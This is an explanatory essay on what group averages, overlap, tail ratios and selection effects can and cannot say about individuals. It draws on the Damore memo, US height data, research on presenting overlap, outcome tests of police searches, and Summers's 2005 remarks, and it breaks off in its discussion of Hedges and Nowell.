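# What group averages can and cannot tell us about an individual

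## What is being claimed when two groups are said to differ on average?

An average summarizes many measurements in one number, and comparing averages is one of the most common ways to describe how groups of people differ. On average, men are taller than women, and women report more anxiety than men. Employers, insurers, doctors and judges often make a group-to-individual inference, which means they use a fact about a group to draw a conclusion about one of its members. Critics of this inference reply that nothing about any particular person follows from an average. Who is right depends on the conclusion being drawn, and people who argue about group differences often have different conclusions in mind without noticing.

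One such quarrel began in July 2017, when James Damore, a software engineer at Google, circulated a memo inside the company criticising its diversity programmes. In *Google's Ideological Echo Chamber*, Damore (2017) argued that men and women differ on average in several traits, partly for biological reasons, and that these differences may partly explain why women hold fewer than half of the jobs in technology and leadership. He wrote that women tend to be more interested in people than in things, more agreeable, and higher in neuroticism (a proneness to anxiety and stress), and that men tend to have a stronger drive for status. In the same paragraph as his explanation, he added that many of the differences are small and the sexes overlap a good deal, so "you can't say anything about an individual given these population level distributions". Google fired him the following month.

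Some women who worked in the industry thought that no one could hold both the explanation and the disclaimer. *Ask A Female Engineer* (Cowansage, 2017) collected answers from several of them under pseudonyms. "Edith" rejected the idea that Damore could write what he did about general populations and then "walk it back" for individuals. Her reason was more practical than logical. She asked how she was to know which colleagues saw her as an outlier among women and which thought the company had hired her for being a woman. "Ida", an engineer at Google, asked why any woman should have to prove that she is not like other women or, if she is, that the trait doesn't affect her work.

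A government lawyer also found the disclaimer insufficient. Damore had complained about his firing to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces US labour-relations law. In the board's advice memo, NLRB (2018), Jayme Sophir noted his "limiting language", such as "on average", but still judged some of his statements discriminatory "notwithstanding [his] 'not all women' disclaimers" (reproduced in Simple Justice's *Damore’s Concerted Critique*, 2018). Sophir recommended dismissing the complaint, which Damore had by then withdrawn, as Morris (2018) reported in Fortune. This judgement was about speech at work and does not show whether the statistics were right.

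Scientists who responded to Damore's memo mostly discussed the size of the differences. In *The Google Memo*, the social psychologist Lee Jussim thought Damore had got nearly all of the science right. David Schmitt, a personality psychologist whose research Damore had cited, was less enthusiastic in the same collection. He accepted that the sexes differ in negative emotion but estimated that sex accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation between people, and he compared using sex to judge someone's personality to operating with an axe.

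Others, such as Debra Soh, a science writer with a doctorate in sexual neuroscience, saw no conflict and read the memo as a plea to treat people as individuals. Damore had written as much, and in a caption quoted in HuffPost's *James Damore Is Not Entirely Wrong*, he warned that "assuming the average is representative ignores this overlap".

### Height as a worked example

Height is a good example for introducing the vocabulary, because the difference between men and women is undisputed and easy to measure. *Anthropometric Reference Data for Children and Adults* (Fryar, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the current official figures for the United States. They come from a national survey that measured the height of 2,690 men and 3,307 women aged 20 and over between August 2021 and August 2023. Only about a quarter of the people sampled came for examination, so the statisticians weighted the results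 to represent the whole population.

| Height in cm | Mean | 5th percentile | 25th | 50th | 75th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 175.1 | 162.2 | 170.0 | 175.2 | 180.1 | 187.2 |
| Women | 161.2 | 149.6 | 156.4 | 161.2 | 166.1 | 172.5 |

The mean is the ordinary average, the sum of the heights divided by the number of people. A percentile is the percentage of a stated group that scores below a given person, so it means little unless the reader knows which group is being used. A man of 170 cm is at the 25th percentile of men, while a woman of the same height is at about the 90th percentile of women.

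The standard deviation measures how widely a group spreads around its mean. To get it, take each person's distance from the mean, square it, average the squares and take the square root. Fryar and colleagues published percentiles but not standard deviations, which can be calculated from the percentiles if heights follow a normal curve. This curve is a symmetrical bell shape, with about 68 per cent of people within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95 per cent within two. Its 5th and 95th percentiles lie 3.29 standard deviations apart. The gap between those percentiles is 25.0 cm for men and 22.9 cm for women, and dividing by 3.29 gives standard deviations of 7.6 cm and 7.0 cm. The curve fits well, since it puts the middle half of men between 170.0 and 180.2 cm and the survey found them between 170.0 and 180.1.

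Dividing the gap between the two group means by the standard deviation within the groups gives the standardised difference, d, which can be compared across traits. For height, d is 13.9 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.9. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so the height gap is more than twice the size they call large.

Damore's memo uses the word "small", which is fair for the sex difference in neuroticism but badly wrong for the difference in preference for people over things. *The Google Memo*, a research review by Heterodox Academy, an association of academics, lists a survey across 53 nations in which the psychologist Richard Lippa found a d of 0.41 for neuroticism, with women higher. Lippa's summary of work on interests gives a d of 1.18 for the preference for people over things.

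The last tool is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. The probability that an American adult is taller than 170 cm is 75 per cent if the adult is a man and about 10 per cent if the adult is a woman. The probability that an adult taller than 170 cm is a man is a different quantity. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, about 750 men and 100 women are taller than 170 cm, so this probability is about 88 per cent.

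### Four conclusions from one gap

Someone who has seen these figures might say that men are taller than women. A listener might then draw a conclusion about every man and every woman, about one person drawn at random, about a particular person they know much more about than sex, or about who will make up a large or selected group. The same 13.9 cm difference has quite different implications for each of these.

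"Men are taller than women" is false if it means that every man is taller than every woman. A woman of 172.5 cm, at the 95th percentile for her sex, is taller than more than a third of men. But she is no evidence against the difference in average height, because the women's average already includes her.

Greenberg (2024), in *How to think about group differences*, describes "oversimplifiers", who turn a small gap in averages into "A's are like this", and "difference deniers", who avoid that mistake by pretending there is no gap. He allows that oversimplifiers are sometimes right. Blue whales are big and mice are small, with no need to add "on average". Human groups almost never separate so cleanly, and they overlap substantially even in height, where d is 1.9.

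Knowing the sex of a person drawn at random helps to predict their height. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, about 43 per cent of adults are taller than 170 cm, but the share is 75 per cent among men and 10 per cent among women. Guessing the overall mean for everybody will typically miss by about 10 cm (the standard deviation of the two sexes together), while guessing the mean for the person's sex will typically miss by about 7 cm.

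Read literally, Damore's disclaimer is mistaken. If two distributions differ in their means, group membership shifts the best guess about a member of whom nothing else is known. How much this improves the guess depends on the trait. Knowing a person's sex cuts the typical error in guessing height by about 28 per cent, but for neuroticism, at Lippa's d of 0.41, it cuts the error by only about 2 per cent. Even if sex accounted for the full 10 per cent of variation that Schmitt named as a ceiling, the error would shrink by only about 5 per cent. Schmitt's comparison to an axe is fair for a trait like that. It is less fair for an interest in people over things, where the error shrinks by about 14 per cent, a modest but not negligible amount. Damore could have defended the claim "You can't say much about an individual" for most of the traits on his list.

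Ten years before the memo, a similar dispute broke out among people who made a point of reasoning in Bayesian terms, holding beliefs as probabilities and revising them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. In *Why Are Individual IQ Differences OK?*, a post now on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky (2007) asked why people accept that individuals differ in intelligence but find the idea of a difference between races horrifying. He argued that individuals bear the disadvantage in either case. His question does not depend on whether such a gap exists or what would cause it.

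One commenter granted that if groups differed on average, "race or sex alone would count as Bayesian evidence" of a person's ability, and that a perfect reasoner looking at all the evidence could use it. But the commenter added that "there aren't any perfect Bayesians" and that real people would discriminate wrongly and do harm. Another commenter thought the uproar over such claims came from a fear of how people who believed them would act. Edith's complaint is similar to these, because she could accept every number in the memo and still object to what her colleagues might do with them.

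The commenter's phrase about "all the evidence" matters because people seldom know someone's sex and nothing else about them. How much the average helps depends on what else they know. If a nurse has just measured a woman at 178 cm, the mean for women adds nothing useful to an estimate of her height. If they know instead that she likes crime novels, the mean is presumably about as useful as it was without that fact.

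Age falls somewhere between the other two cases. Fryar and colleagues found a mean of 163.5 cm for women in their twenties and 170.5 cm for men aged 80 and over, so the expected gap between a young woman and a very old man is 7 cm, about half the usual figure. The overall gap between the sexes was 13.9 cm in all three cases, so no one can tell from that figure alone how much weight to give it. Edith's and Ida's colleagues had the same problem. They had seen code, meetings and finished projects, and they could not tell from a d of 0.41, or even of 1.18, whether the average for women should still count for anything once they had that evidence.

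A small average difference can become very dependable when large groups are compared. If women score higher than men on neuroticism by a d of 0.41, and both sets of scores follow normal curves of equal width, a randomly chosen woman will score higher than a randomly chosen man about 61 times in 100, which is not much better than a coin toss. But the average of 100 randomly chosen women will be higher than that of 100 randomly chosen men about 998 times in 1,000, because individual variation largely cancels out in the averages while the gap between the population means stays the same. So a difference that is nearly useless for judging one applicant can still be a real fact about a population.

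Selection can enlarge the effect. If a club admitted only people taller than 170 cm from a population with equal numbers of each sex, about 88 per cent of its members would be men, and the imbalance would grow if the club raised the minimum height. Yet every member, woman or man, would be taller than 170 cm, and anyone in the club who doubted this of the women because women are shorter on average would be plainly wrong.

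This is the best case for Damore's pairing of explanation and disclaimer, and I think it shows that the two are consistent, but not that the explanation is true. The club is mostly male because it selects on height. Similarly, a gap in neuroticism or interests can affect who works in software only if the trait influences who applies, who gets hired or who stays. The evolutionary biologist Suzanne Sadedin, quoted at length in Washington Monthly, challenged that link. She wrote that neuroticism might keep women from being promoted, but that she knew of no evidence that it made them worse at their jobs, or that any known sex difference made women worse at software engineering. Crooked Timber's *From a logical point of view …* goes further and treats the true distributions of programming ability as more or less unknown and not worth estimating.

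Neither objection fully rules out an explanation based on interests, since people who are equally good at a job can differ in how much they want to do it. But population averages may also not hold for the people within a company. Researchers writing in Quillette (2017) reported that female company directors in Sweden were much less "people-oriented" than Swedish women in general, and that women with MBAs and female directors in finance were, if anything, less averse to risk than the men around them.

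## How can two groups overlap heavily and still place people at different percentiles?

Overlap is the area that two distribution curves share, and a high overlap does not give a person the same percentile in both groups. Damore nevertheless treated the overlap between the sexes as a reason to say nothing about any one person. If the groups follow normal curves of equal width, anyone who knows d can calculate both the overlap and the percentiles.

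Suppose two groups take a test. One averages 50 and the other 55, each with a standard deviation of 10, so d is 0.5. The calculations use the function Φ (phi), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve below a point z standard deviations above the mean, or below the mean if z is negative. Φ(0) is 50 per cent, Φ(1) is about 84 per cent and Φ(−1) is about 16 per cent.

The curves cross at 52.5, halfway between the means. The area they share consists of the members of the higher group who score below 52.5 and the members of the lower group who score above it. The crossing point is d/2 standard deviations from each mean, so each part is Φ(−d/2), or 40 per cent of a group. The overlap is therefore 2Φ(−d/2), or 80 per cent.

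The lower group's mean is d standard deviations below the higher group's, so Φ(d), or 69 per cent, of the higher group score above the lower group's mean. A random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group when the first score minus the second is above zero. These differences average 5 points, but they vary more than single scores do because the two variances add. Their standard deviation is 10 × √2, or about 14 points, so the chance that the member of the higher group scores higher is Φ(d/√2), or 64 per cent.

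*Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities* (Del Giudice, 2022) collects these formulas and the one for variance explained. The formulas give the following results for three sizes of gap.

| | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, 2Φ(−d/2) | 92% | 80% | 62% |
| Share of the higher group above the lower group's mean, Φ(d) | 58% | 69% | 84% |
| Chance that a random member of the higher group outscores one of the lower, Φ(d/√2) | 56% | 64% | 76% |
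| Percentile of the lower group's median member within the higher group, Φ(−d) | 42nd | 31st | 16th |
| Variance explained by group, d²/(d² + 4) | 1% | 6% | 20% |
| Cut in the typical error of a guess about one person | 0.5% | 3% | 11% |

For psychological sex differences, the left-hand column is the most typical. Del Giudice cites two large syntheses in which about 80 per cent of the differences were smaller than a d of 0.35 and only 1 or 2 per cent were larger than 1.0. Small gaps on several traits can still combine into a larger one. He also notes that Jacob Cohen, the psychologist after whom d is named, meant "small", "medium" and "large" as rough guesses for researchers planning a study, not as judgments about whether a difference matters.

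### One score, two percentiles

In the test example, a person who scores 50 is at the 50th percentile of the lower group but only the 31st of the higher. A person who scores 60 is at the 84th percentile of the lower group and the 69th of the higher.

This is compatible with an overlap of 80 per cent. If we take 1,000 people from each group and pair members of one group with members of the other who have the same score, we can make about 803 pairs, leaving 197 people unpaired in each group. The pairs contribute nothing to the gap in averages, so all of it comes from the unpaired people. Among them, those from the higher group outscore those from the lower by about 25 points on average.

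Adding 5 points to every score in the lower group would turn its curve into the higher group's curve, so nobody needs to have gained 25 points for the curves to look like this. An overlap of 80 per cent can therefore come from a small shift that affects everybody, and it does not show that 80 per cent of people are unaffected.

A real gap of almost this size appears in the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) compares how much 2,202 Americans and 911 Yemenis in the survey trusted science. The Yemenis trusted it more on average, with a d of 0.51 and an overlap of 80 per cent. If the answers are close to normally distributed, the median American stands at about the 31st percentile of Yemenis.

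Two overlap figures can be compared only if they define overlap in the same way. Some psychologists divide the shared area by the whole area that the two curves cover together, while others divide it by the area of one curve. The same data can therefore give 67 per cent by the first method and 80 per cent by the second. Del Giudice finds the first harder to interpret and sides with those who prefer the second.

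### What the group label adds to a guess

As with height, knowing a person's group improves a guess about them, but here only a little. If the groups are equally large, a guess of the overall mean, 52.5, is typically off by about 10.3 points. A guess of the person's group mean is typically off by 10 points, which is about 3 per cent less.

The gain is also small when measured as variance explained. The variance within each group is 100 (the square of 10). Each group mean lies 2.5 points from the overall mean, which adds 6.25 (the square of 2.5) and brings the total to 106.25. Group membership accounts for 6.25 of that, or about 6 per cent. In terms of d, this share is d²/(d² + 4). The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it shrinks by a smaller percentage than the variance does.

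Guessing a person's group from their score alone is not much easier. Someone who guesses "higher group" whenever the score is above 52.5 will be right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

Statistical significance does not improve a guess about one person either. *Statistical essentialism* (2015) illustrates this with a study so large that more than 99 per cent of repetitions would detect the gap, although scores within one group run from about −3 to +3 around a mean of 0. A confidence interval around a mean shows how precisely researchers know the mean, and most people in the group may well fall outside it. In very large samples, almost any difference is statistically significant. This is one reason Dick, Comer and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Associations Redux*, recommend judging the size of an effect separately and translating it into everyday terms,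 such as the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other.

### Why the extremes are different

Del Giudice warns that people too easily dismiss a small share of variance explained. The tails of the test example show why a small share can matter. About 2.3 per cent of the lower group score above 70, two standard deviations above their mean, compared with 6.7 per cent of the higher group, which gives a tail ratio of about 2.9. Above 80, the shares are 0.13 and 0.62 per cent, and the ratio is about 4.6. In general, the ratio is Φ(d − z)/Φ(−z), where z is the distance of the cut-off above the lower mean in standard deviations. The ratio rises with the cut-off because a normal curve drops by a larger proportion with each further point above its mean, so the 5-point difference between the group means has a larger effect further out.

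Discover's *When little differences matter a great deal* makes the same argument about professional basketball, which recruits from the far end of the height distribution, much like a club with a minimum height. The argument holds for questions about who reaches the extreme, but it gives no reason to treat ordinary members of the taller population differently. In the test example, more than 99 per cent of the higher group score below 80.

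The exact ratios, however, depend on both curves being normal and equally wide. The table below shows, for groups of equal size, how many members of the second group score above each of three cut-offs for every member of the first who does. The logistic curve in the third row looks much like a normal curve but has somewhat heavier tails.

| Assumed curves | Overlap | Above 60 | Above 70 | Above 80 |
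|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, means 50 and 55, both standard deviations 10 | 80% | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Normal, means 50 and 55, standard deviations 10 and 12.5 | 80% | 2.2 | 5.1 | 17 |
| Logistic, means 50 and 55, both standard deviations 10 | 78% | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Normal, both means 50, standard deviations 10 and 11 | 95% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The second row rescales a worked example from *Overlapping Normal Distributions* (Linacre, 1996), which used a chart to find an overlap of about 80 per cent for groups with unequal spreads. The overlap is the same as in the first row, but the ratio above 80 is nearly four times as large. In the third row the overlap is almost unchanged, but the ratio levels off just below 2.5 as the cut-off rises. Nobody could distinguish these three cases by their overlap alone, and few samples contain enough people above 80 to show which case applies.

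The groups in the last row have identical averages, so d is zero, and the wider group still supplies 2.4 times as many people above 80. It supplies 2.4 times as many below 20 as well. A difference in spread of this size is realistic. Del Giudice reports that the ratio of male to female variance in personality and cognition is often below 1.2 and rarely above 1.5, and here the ratio is 1.21. (The second row, at 1.56, is slightly beyond that range.)

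When spreads differ, the group with the lower average can even have a larger share of its members at very high scores. Suppose the group with the standard deviation of 11 averages 50, and the other group averages 52 with a standard deviation of 10. Nearly equal shares of the two groups score above 70, but the share above 80 is about 25% larger in the group with the lower average.

Differences in spread also matter to people making choices for themselves. *Intuition for distribution differences*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, compares the scores of people who had received a treatment with those of the wider population. The post doesn't name the score, but higher is better. The treated group's mean was 3.3, between the means for the whole country (3.1) and for city-dwellers (3.5), so the treatment seemed to make no difference. But most of the treated people did better than the population,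 while roughly the bottom third did worse, and the risk of scoring zero about doubled. The sample was small and the blogger had not yet tested whether chance could explain the differences, so the example is more useful as a lesson in reading data than as evidence about the treatment.

Del Giudice therefore advises "special caution" with tail ratios calculated from a formula. Researchers with large samples of test scores often count the people above the cut-off instead.

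### Measuring overlap when the curves are not normal

The overlap formula can also fail, though the data must depart further from the assumptions. In *Not normal*, Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026) tested the formula on simulated data. They drew one sample from a normal curve and another from a curve whose mean, spread and skew (lopsidedness) they varied, repeating this 2,000 times for each combination. They then compared the overlap calculated from d with a non-parametric estimate, which assumes no particular curve. For that estimate, a computer smooths each sample into its own curve and measures the area that lies under both curves.

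The overlap calculated from d was accurate when the spreads were equal and badly biased when one standard deviation was five times the other. The non-parametric estimate performed well in both cases. It was weakest when the two samples came from the same population, because two finite samples never coincide exactly and the estimate therefore falls short of 100 per cent. A fivefold difference in standard deviation means a variance ratio of 25, far outside the range Del Giudice describes as usual for the sexes, so the simulation is no reason to distrust the formula for ordinary comparisons of men and women. The simulation is more relevant to measurements such as reaction times, which tend to have a long tail of slow responses.

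*How do my distributions differ?* (Calignano, Perugini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with reaction times. Twenty-nine people read common and rare English words, with average times of 0.77 and 0.86 and a variance of 0.07 for both. Those figures give a d of about 0.34 and, by the formula, an overlap of about 86 per cent. The non-parametric estimate was 64 per cent. The small sample could explain some of the gap, but the two sets of times also differed in shape, which d does not measure.

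Calignano and colleagues test whether such a shortfall might be due to chance by shuffling the labels on the data thousands of times and counting how often the shuffled sets overlap as little as the real ones. Because the test is based on overlap, it can detect a difference between groups with equal means. In one of their examples, a sample from a bell-shaped distribution and a sample from a flat one had almost the same average but an estimated overlap of only 46 per cent.

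*Beyond Pairwise* (2026) extends the measure with non-parametric estimates of the overlap among more than two groups at once. *Beyond Group Means and Into the World of Individuals* (2025) compares overlap with other methods for comparing whole distributions of reaction times, and defines it equivalently as one minus half the total absolute difference between the two curves. Swapping the groups does not change this value, so the overlap alone does not show which group scores higher. Perugini and colleagues recommend plotting the data before choosing a measure, and reporting d together with the overlap when the distributions differ in shape but the averages still matter.

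### Which number should researchers report?

Hanel and colleagues want researchers to report similarities alongside differences. They renamed the overlap the "percentage of common responses" and calculated it for 22 values, attitudes and kinds of trust among 86,272 people in 60 countries. It averaged 93 per cent across comparisons by sex, age, education, income, religion and country. The average was 97 per cent between men and women and 84 per cent between pairs of countries.

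Hanel and colleagues count two groups as more different than similar only if they overlap by less than 50 per cent and their medians differ by more than half the length of the scale. Only 274 of the 41,821 comparisons they tallied met both conditions, and all 274 were between countries. Men's and women's heights would not meet both. They overlap by only about 34 per cent in the American survey, but the medians are 14 cm apart, which is less than a third of the range that contains 99 per cent of adults, the sort of range Hanel and colleagues suggest for measures without fixed ends. If even the sex difference in height falls short, almost any two groups will count as similar under this standard.

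Their experiments on how people read charts are more useful. In one, 291 people rated how similar two groups were, on a slider from 0 to 100, after seeing the same data as overlapping normal curves, bar charts of the averages or overlapping histograms. At a d of 0.5, the average ratings were 78 for the curves, 65 for the bar charts and 57 for the histograms. Hanel and colleagues call the people who saw the curves the most accurate because the overlap was 80 per cent, but this makes the overlap the correct answer by definition, and the instructions asked only how "different or similar" the groups were. People who saw the curves gave ratings close to the overlap at nearly every size of gap, which suggests that they were judging the shared area by eye, but doesn't show that they understood the groups any better.

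In another experiment, Hanel and colleagues showed 251 British people how British and Polish respondents had rated ten values. The two groups' ratings overlapped by 88 per cent on average. People who saw bar charts with a shortened vertical axis, which magnifies small gaps, rated the similarity of the two nations' values at 26 out of 100, compared with 68 among those who saw overlapping curves and 74 among those who saw bar charts with the full axis. They also rated a typical Polish person less favourably, at 68 out of 100 against 77 in both other groups. This is good evidence against shortened axes, which 41 articles in the same journal had used in 2017. But the experiment only weakly supports replacing averages with overlap, because full-axis bar charts of averages did just as well.

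Maio, one of the researchers, said in the University of Bath's *More unites us than divides us say researchers* that stressing small differences over larger similarities "leads people to misinterpret findings and may exacerbate prejudices". The clearest support for the first half of that claim comes from Holder and Xiong's *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022). They showed 329 people the wages of restaurant staff in four groups, either as bars or as a scatter of dots with one dot per worker and a mark at each average. Neither chart included any information about why the groups earned different amounts. Yet people who saw the bars, which hid the spread within each group, agreed more with explanations such as one group working harder than another, by about 7 points out of 100. This result does not depend on how similarity between groups is measured.

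The term "common responses" can also mislead, because a 90 per cent overlap between men's and women's pay does not mean that 90 per cent of them earn the same salary. Hanel and colleagues suggest that a pay gap of d = 0.24 within a company is easier to grasp when described that way, with women earning less in most of the remaining cases. But if the company paid every woman 0.24 standard deviations less than a man in the same job, and men and women held the same mix of jobs, the overlap would still be about 90 per cent, and no woman would be paid the same as her male counterpart.

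Readers' preferences do not settle which description of a group difference is best. In *Beyond Reporting Statistical Significance*, Hanel and Mehler asked 652 people across three studies how informative they found different descriptions of the same gap. Of these people, 69 per cent found the share of one group above the other's mean more informative than Cohen's d, and 15 per cent found it less informative. The first study's descriptions included 67 per cent of one group being above the other's mean, a 62 per cent chance that a random member of one group would score higher than a random member of the other, an overlap of 83 per cent, and 4 per cent of variance explained. Participants rated overlap below the first two. The statement that the difference was statistically significant had the highest average rating, though not significantly higher than those two, even though it doesn't give the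 size of the difference. Hanel and Mehler conclude that the choice may depend on what a researcher wants to highlight, which leaves researchers plenty of room to pick the description that favours their argument.

Del Giudice says the choice of measure depends on the question, and calls both mean differences and overlap "uninformative" when the question is about the tails. His account of measurement error gives another reason not to equate overlap with similarity. Reliability is the share of variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people. Random error lowers reliability and widens both curves without moving their means, which makes the groups look more alike than they are. If the true d is 1.0, a test with a reliability of 50 per cent will show a d of about 0.71, and the overlap will rise from 62 to 72 per cent.

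The people Greenberg calls difference deniers can also use overlap to support their view. *The negligible biological impact of reproductive history on aging* examines a reported one-year gap in length of life between women who have had children and women who have not, with a standard deviation of 9.1 years. The paper concludes from a d of 0.11 and an overlap of 95.6 per cent that the groups are "functionally identical" for the vast majority. That is close to true for predicting how long one woman will live. But if the gap is a full year, a pension fund with 100,000 members in each group should expect to make about 100,000 more years of payments to one group than to the other.

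## What does a gap in averages say about people who have passed a selection?

A gap in averages can greatly affect how many members of each group pass a selection, yet we may learn almost nothing from it about the people who pass. Suppose a university uses the test from the previous section (averages of 50 and 55, d = 0.5) and admits everyone who scores above 70. It then admits 2.3 per cent of the lower-scoring group and 6.7 per cent of the higher-scoring group, so if the groups are equally large, about three out of four students come from the higher-scoring group.

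If scores are normally distributed, the members of a group who score above a bar average μ + σφ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)). The whole group has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the bar is z standard deviations above the mean. Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of the group above the bar. In the lower group, z is 2 and φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) is 2.37, so the students who pass average 73.7. In the higher group, z is 1.5 and the ratio is 1.94, so they average 74.4. The 5-point gap has shrunk to 0.7 points, or 0.07 standard deviations.

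| Bar | Lower group passing | Higher group passing | Tail ratio | Gap in average score among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 60 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 70 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 80 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 | 0.4 |

Raising the bar increases the higher group's share of the students admitted, but it also brings the scores of admitted students from the two groups closer together. A normal curve falls steeply beyond a high bar, so most people who pass score only slightly above it. When the bar is 70, 73 per cent of the students admitted from the lower group and 66 per cent of those from the higher group score below 75.

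The remaining gap is a little larger relative to the spread of the students' own scores, which is narrow. Their standard deviation is less than 4 points, so d is about 0.18 within the university. A random student from the higher group will outscore a random student from the lower group about 55 times in 100, compared with 64 times in 100 before selection. But if the test measures ability exactly, two students with a score of 73 are equally able, so anyone who can see the scores learns nothing more about a student's ability from knowing their group.

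In *The Greater Male Variability Hypothesis*, a follow-up to Heterodox Academy's review of the Damore memo, Stevens (2017) applied this reasoning to Google. Stevens wrote that differences in interests and in variability may help explain why fewer women apply, but that the women who do are "just as capable as the larger number of men in the pool". That follows only if everyone has passed the same bar and the bar measures ability itself. If the test is noisy, part of the original gap remains among people with equal scores, as a later section explains.

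### If the bar differs between groups

If the university lowers the bar to 65 for the lower-scoring group so that it admits equal shares of both groups, 6.7 per cent of each get in. The admitted students average 69.4 and 74.4, so the full 5-point gap returns. If the admissions office is instead biased against the lower-scoring group and requires 75 from its applicants, only 0.6 per cent of them get in, and they average 78.2, nearly 4 points more than the other students.

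Edith, the engineer, wondered which colleagues thought Google had hired her for being a woman. She was in effect asking what they believed about Google's hiring standard, which they could not have learned from the average for women in general.

Selection can also be stricter for one group than another without anyone intending it. In a news release from UW–Madison, the psychologist Janet Hyde pointed out that more girls than boys take the SAT, the American college admissions test, because more girls go to college. This means "dipping farther down into the distribution of female talent", which lowers the girls' average. The gap among test-takers may therefore differ from the gap between all boys and all girls.

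### What success rates reveal about the bar

Outsiders usually see the results of a selection but not the standard applicants had to meet. In 1957 the economist Gary Becker proposed inferring the standard from the results, a method called an outcome test. For example, if a bank's minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank has presumably lent only to unusually safe minority applicants.

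*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example of how the outcome test can fail. Suppose each white driver has either a 1 or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, each black driver has either a 1 or a 50 per cent chance, and police officers can tell which drivers have the higher chance. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10 per cent chance will find contraband on 75 per cent of the white drivers they search and 50 per cent of the black drivers. Under the outcome test, the lower rate for black drivers would indicate bias against them, even though officers used the same threshold for everyone.

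A success rate includes everyone who passed the bar, even those well past it, but only people close to the bar show where it is. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. The 0.7-point gap in the university example is a mild case. An auditor who saw only the students' averages might think the university had demanded more of the group with the higher average. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) makes the same argument about hiring, where an auditor sees how the people hired turn out but not how qualified all the candidates were.

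An auditor who also looks at selection rates still cannot always tell which group is treated more harshly. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two cases to show this. In both, officers search 71 per cent of "red" drivers and 64 per cent of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39 and 44 per cent of those searches. In the first case, officers search red drivers whose chance of carrying contraband is above 30 per cent and blue drivers whose chance is above 35 per cent, so they are harsher on the red group. In the second, the bars are 30 per cent for red drivers and 25 per cent for blue drivers, so officers are harsher on the blue group.

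They also examined 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014. In Raleigh, officers searched 4 per cent of black drivers and 2 per cent of white drivers, and found contraband in 16 per cent of the searches of black drivers and 13 per cent of the searches of white drivers. The outcome test indicates that Raleigh's officers were biased against white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues instead estimated the bars and the distributions of risk together, and put the bar for a search at a 6 per cent chance of finding contraband for black drivers and 9 per cent for white drivers. Their method assumes a particular family of curves, and they concede that it is hard to be sure which test is right about Raleigh.

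Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, proved that comparisons of decision rates and outcome rates are reliable when they agree, provided that the ratio between the two groups' risk curves only rises or only falls as risk increases. Under that condition, if a bank lends to a smaller share of one group and those borrowers repay more often, the bank holds that group to a higher standard. Using this test, Gaebler and Goel found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people in 2.8 million police stops in California.

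Normal curves meet the condition only if they have equal width. Gaebler and Goel found that their test tolerates moderate departures from the condition, but unequal widths matter when comparing men and women, because a well-known argument about scientists is that men's abilities vary more.

### Lawrence Summers and the top of the distribution

In January 2005 Lawrence Summers, then president of Harvard, spoke at a conference about why women hold so few tenured posts in science and engineering at top universities. In *Remarks at NBER Conference on Diversifying the Science & Engineering Workforce* (Summers, 2005), he listed three explanations in what he thought was their order of importance. The first was that top jobs demand near-total commitment, which married men had historically been readier to give than married women. The second was "different availability of aptitude at the high end",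 and the third was socialisation and discrimination.

Summers's claim about aptitude did not require any difference in averages. He said that men vary more than women in many attributes, including height, IQ and mathematical ability, an idea known as the greater male variability hypothesis, which dates from the nineteenth century. He reasoned that physicists at a leading research university are perhaps three and a half or four standard deviations above the mean, where a small difference in spread greatly changes the ratio of men to women. From a ratio of two boys to one girl in the top 5 per cent of twelfth graders, he inferred that the standard deviation was about 20 per cent larger for males, then extrapolated to get "five to one, at the high end". He called the calculation "very crude" and said he was sure it was wrong.

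A two-to-one ratio does imply that men's standard deviation is 20 per cent larger, if both curves are normal with equal means. But a 20 per cent difference means a male-to-female variance ratio of 1.44, and most large studies of mathematics scores have found ratios between about 1.05 and 1.25. At three and a half standard deviations above the women's mean, a variance ratio of 1.44 gives 7.6 men for every woman, more than Summers said. A variance ratio of 1.21 gives 3.1, and 1.11 gives 1.9. A small gap in averages favouring men would raise all three figures, but the conclusion still depends heavily on the 20 per cent figure, which Summers probably set too high.

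### The evidence on means, spreads and tails

The best early evidence came from national samples. Hedges and Nowell's 1995 paper, *Sex Differences in Mental Test Scores, Variability, and Numbers of High-Scoring Individuals*, analysed six American surveys from 1960 to 1992, the largest of which tested 73,425 fifteen-year-olds. In the five surveys with detailed results, boys' average lead in mathematics ranged from a d of 0.03 to 0.26, and the variance ratio from 1.05 to 1.25. Girls did better on average in reading and much better in writing, and boys outnumbered them among the weakest readers.

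In the 1960 survey there were 1.3 boys for every girl in the top 10 per cent in mathematics, 1.5 in the top 5 per cent and 7.0 in the top 1 per cent. The usual formula, which assumes normal curves, would give only about 2.5 in the top 1 per cent based on that survey's mean gap and variance ratio.

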